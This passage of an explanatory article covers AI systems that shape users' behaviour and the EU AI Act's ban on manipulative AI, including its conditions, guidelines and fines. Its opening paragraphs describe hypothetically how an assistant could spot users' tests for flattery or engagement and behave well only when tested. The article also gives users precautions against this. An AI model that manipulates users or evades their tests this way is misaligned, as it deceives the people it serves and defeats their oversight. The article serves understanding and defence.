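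How much a test limits the algorithm's influence depends on what the test measures. If it checks for flattering phrases, an assistant can drop them and still agree with everything. A user's resting preference is closer to a steering algorithm's target, so keeping that preference within a range limits how far the algorithm can move any one person. The algorithm could still move many people slightly, or change something the audit doesn't measure. If it moved everybody, the "natural" range would shift too, unless the auditor had measured that range in people who never used the service.

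A system that modeled its users well might also get around their tests of whether it is training them. If someone mutes an app's notifications to see whether they visit less, the app could make each visit more rewarding, so that visits stay level and the notifications look harmless. If someone tests an assistant for flattery with an obviously foolish business plan, the assistant could recognize the test and criticize that plan, but keep praising plausible ones.

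Users can make a test harder for an assistant to recognize by using real plans, picking the test dates at random and keeping their notes on paper, where the system can't read them. These precautions work best against a system that has to recognize a test to evade it, but they do little against one that has learned to influence people only in ways the common tests miss.

### What EU law requires someone to prove

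The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's guidelines set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

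- Someone has put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behavior substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

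The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behavior and the harm. They are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that authorities must judge each case on its own facts.

The ban doesn't require proof that the company meant to manipulate people, since the effect is enough. It can therefore cover algorithms that learn a harmful strategy no engineer chose. It can also apply when people know about a technique but can't resist it, so users who notice the influence can still be protected.

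The other requirements are harder to meet. A single user can seldom show what they would have decided without the system. The Future of Privacy Forum says the law's idea of distortion is similar to the one in EU consumer law, which requires showing only that a practice is likely to influence people's decisions. Randomized experiments could provide that evidence, and companies are usually in the best position to run them.

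Proving harm may be the largest obstacle. In the experiments on companion apps, even the most effective reply to a goodbye delayed people only briefly, which is hardly a significant harm by itself. Cumulative effects count under the guidelines, as do severity, scale, duration and people's vulnerability, but someone would still have to show that many small delays added up to serious harm. Shaping poses the same problem because each step is deliberately small.

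Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists the guidelines' examples of AI systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, which include companion systems designed to increase engagement, as long as they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure users, count as manipulative or deceptive when they are likely to cause significant harm.

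The example closest to shaping is an AI toy that keeps children interested by encouraging them to complete increasingly risky challenges. Like shaping, it gradually raises the requirement. The toy falls under a neighboring ban on exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation, and the danger to the child makes significant harm much easier to show. This ban does not list loneliness as a vulnerability, so a case about a lonely adult would normally have to meet the conditions of the general ban on manipulation.

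The word "subliminal" is a poor guide to what people should worry about. The guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and messages hidden under other sounds. In the careful experiments with masked symbols, people learned nothing from cues they could not see. Shaping uses rewards that people can see, so a case against it would probably have to rely on the words "purposefully manipulative".

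The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives these figures in a report on another ban, which was added to the same article on December 2, 2026 and covers AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

When the EU announced a new enforcement team in July 2026, the Commission named "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that its AI rules cover (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But the first enforcement test concerns incidents at AI laboratories, not the manipulation of users (Euronews, 2026, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*).
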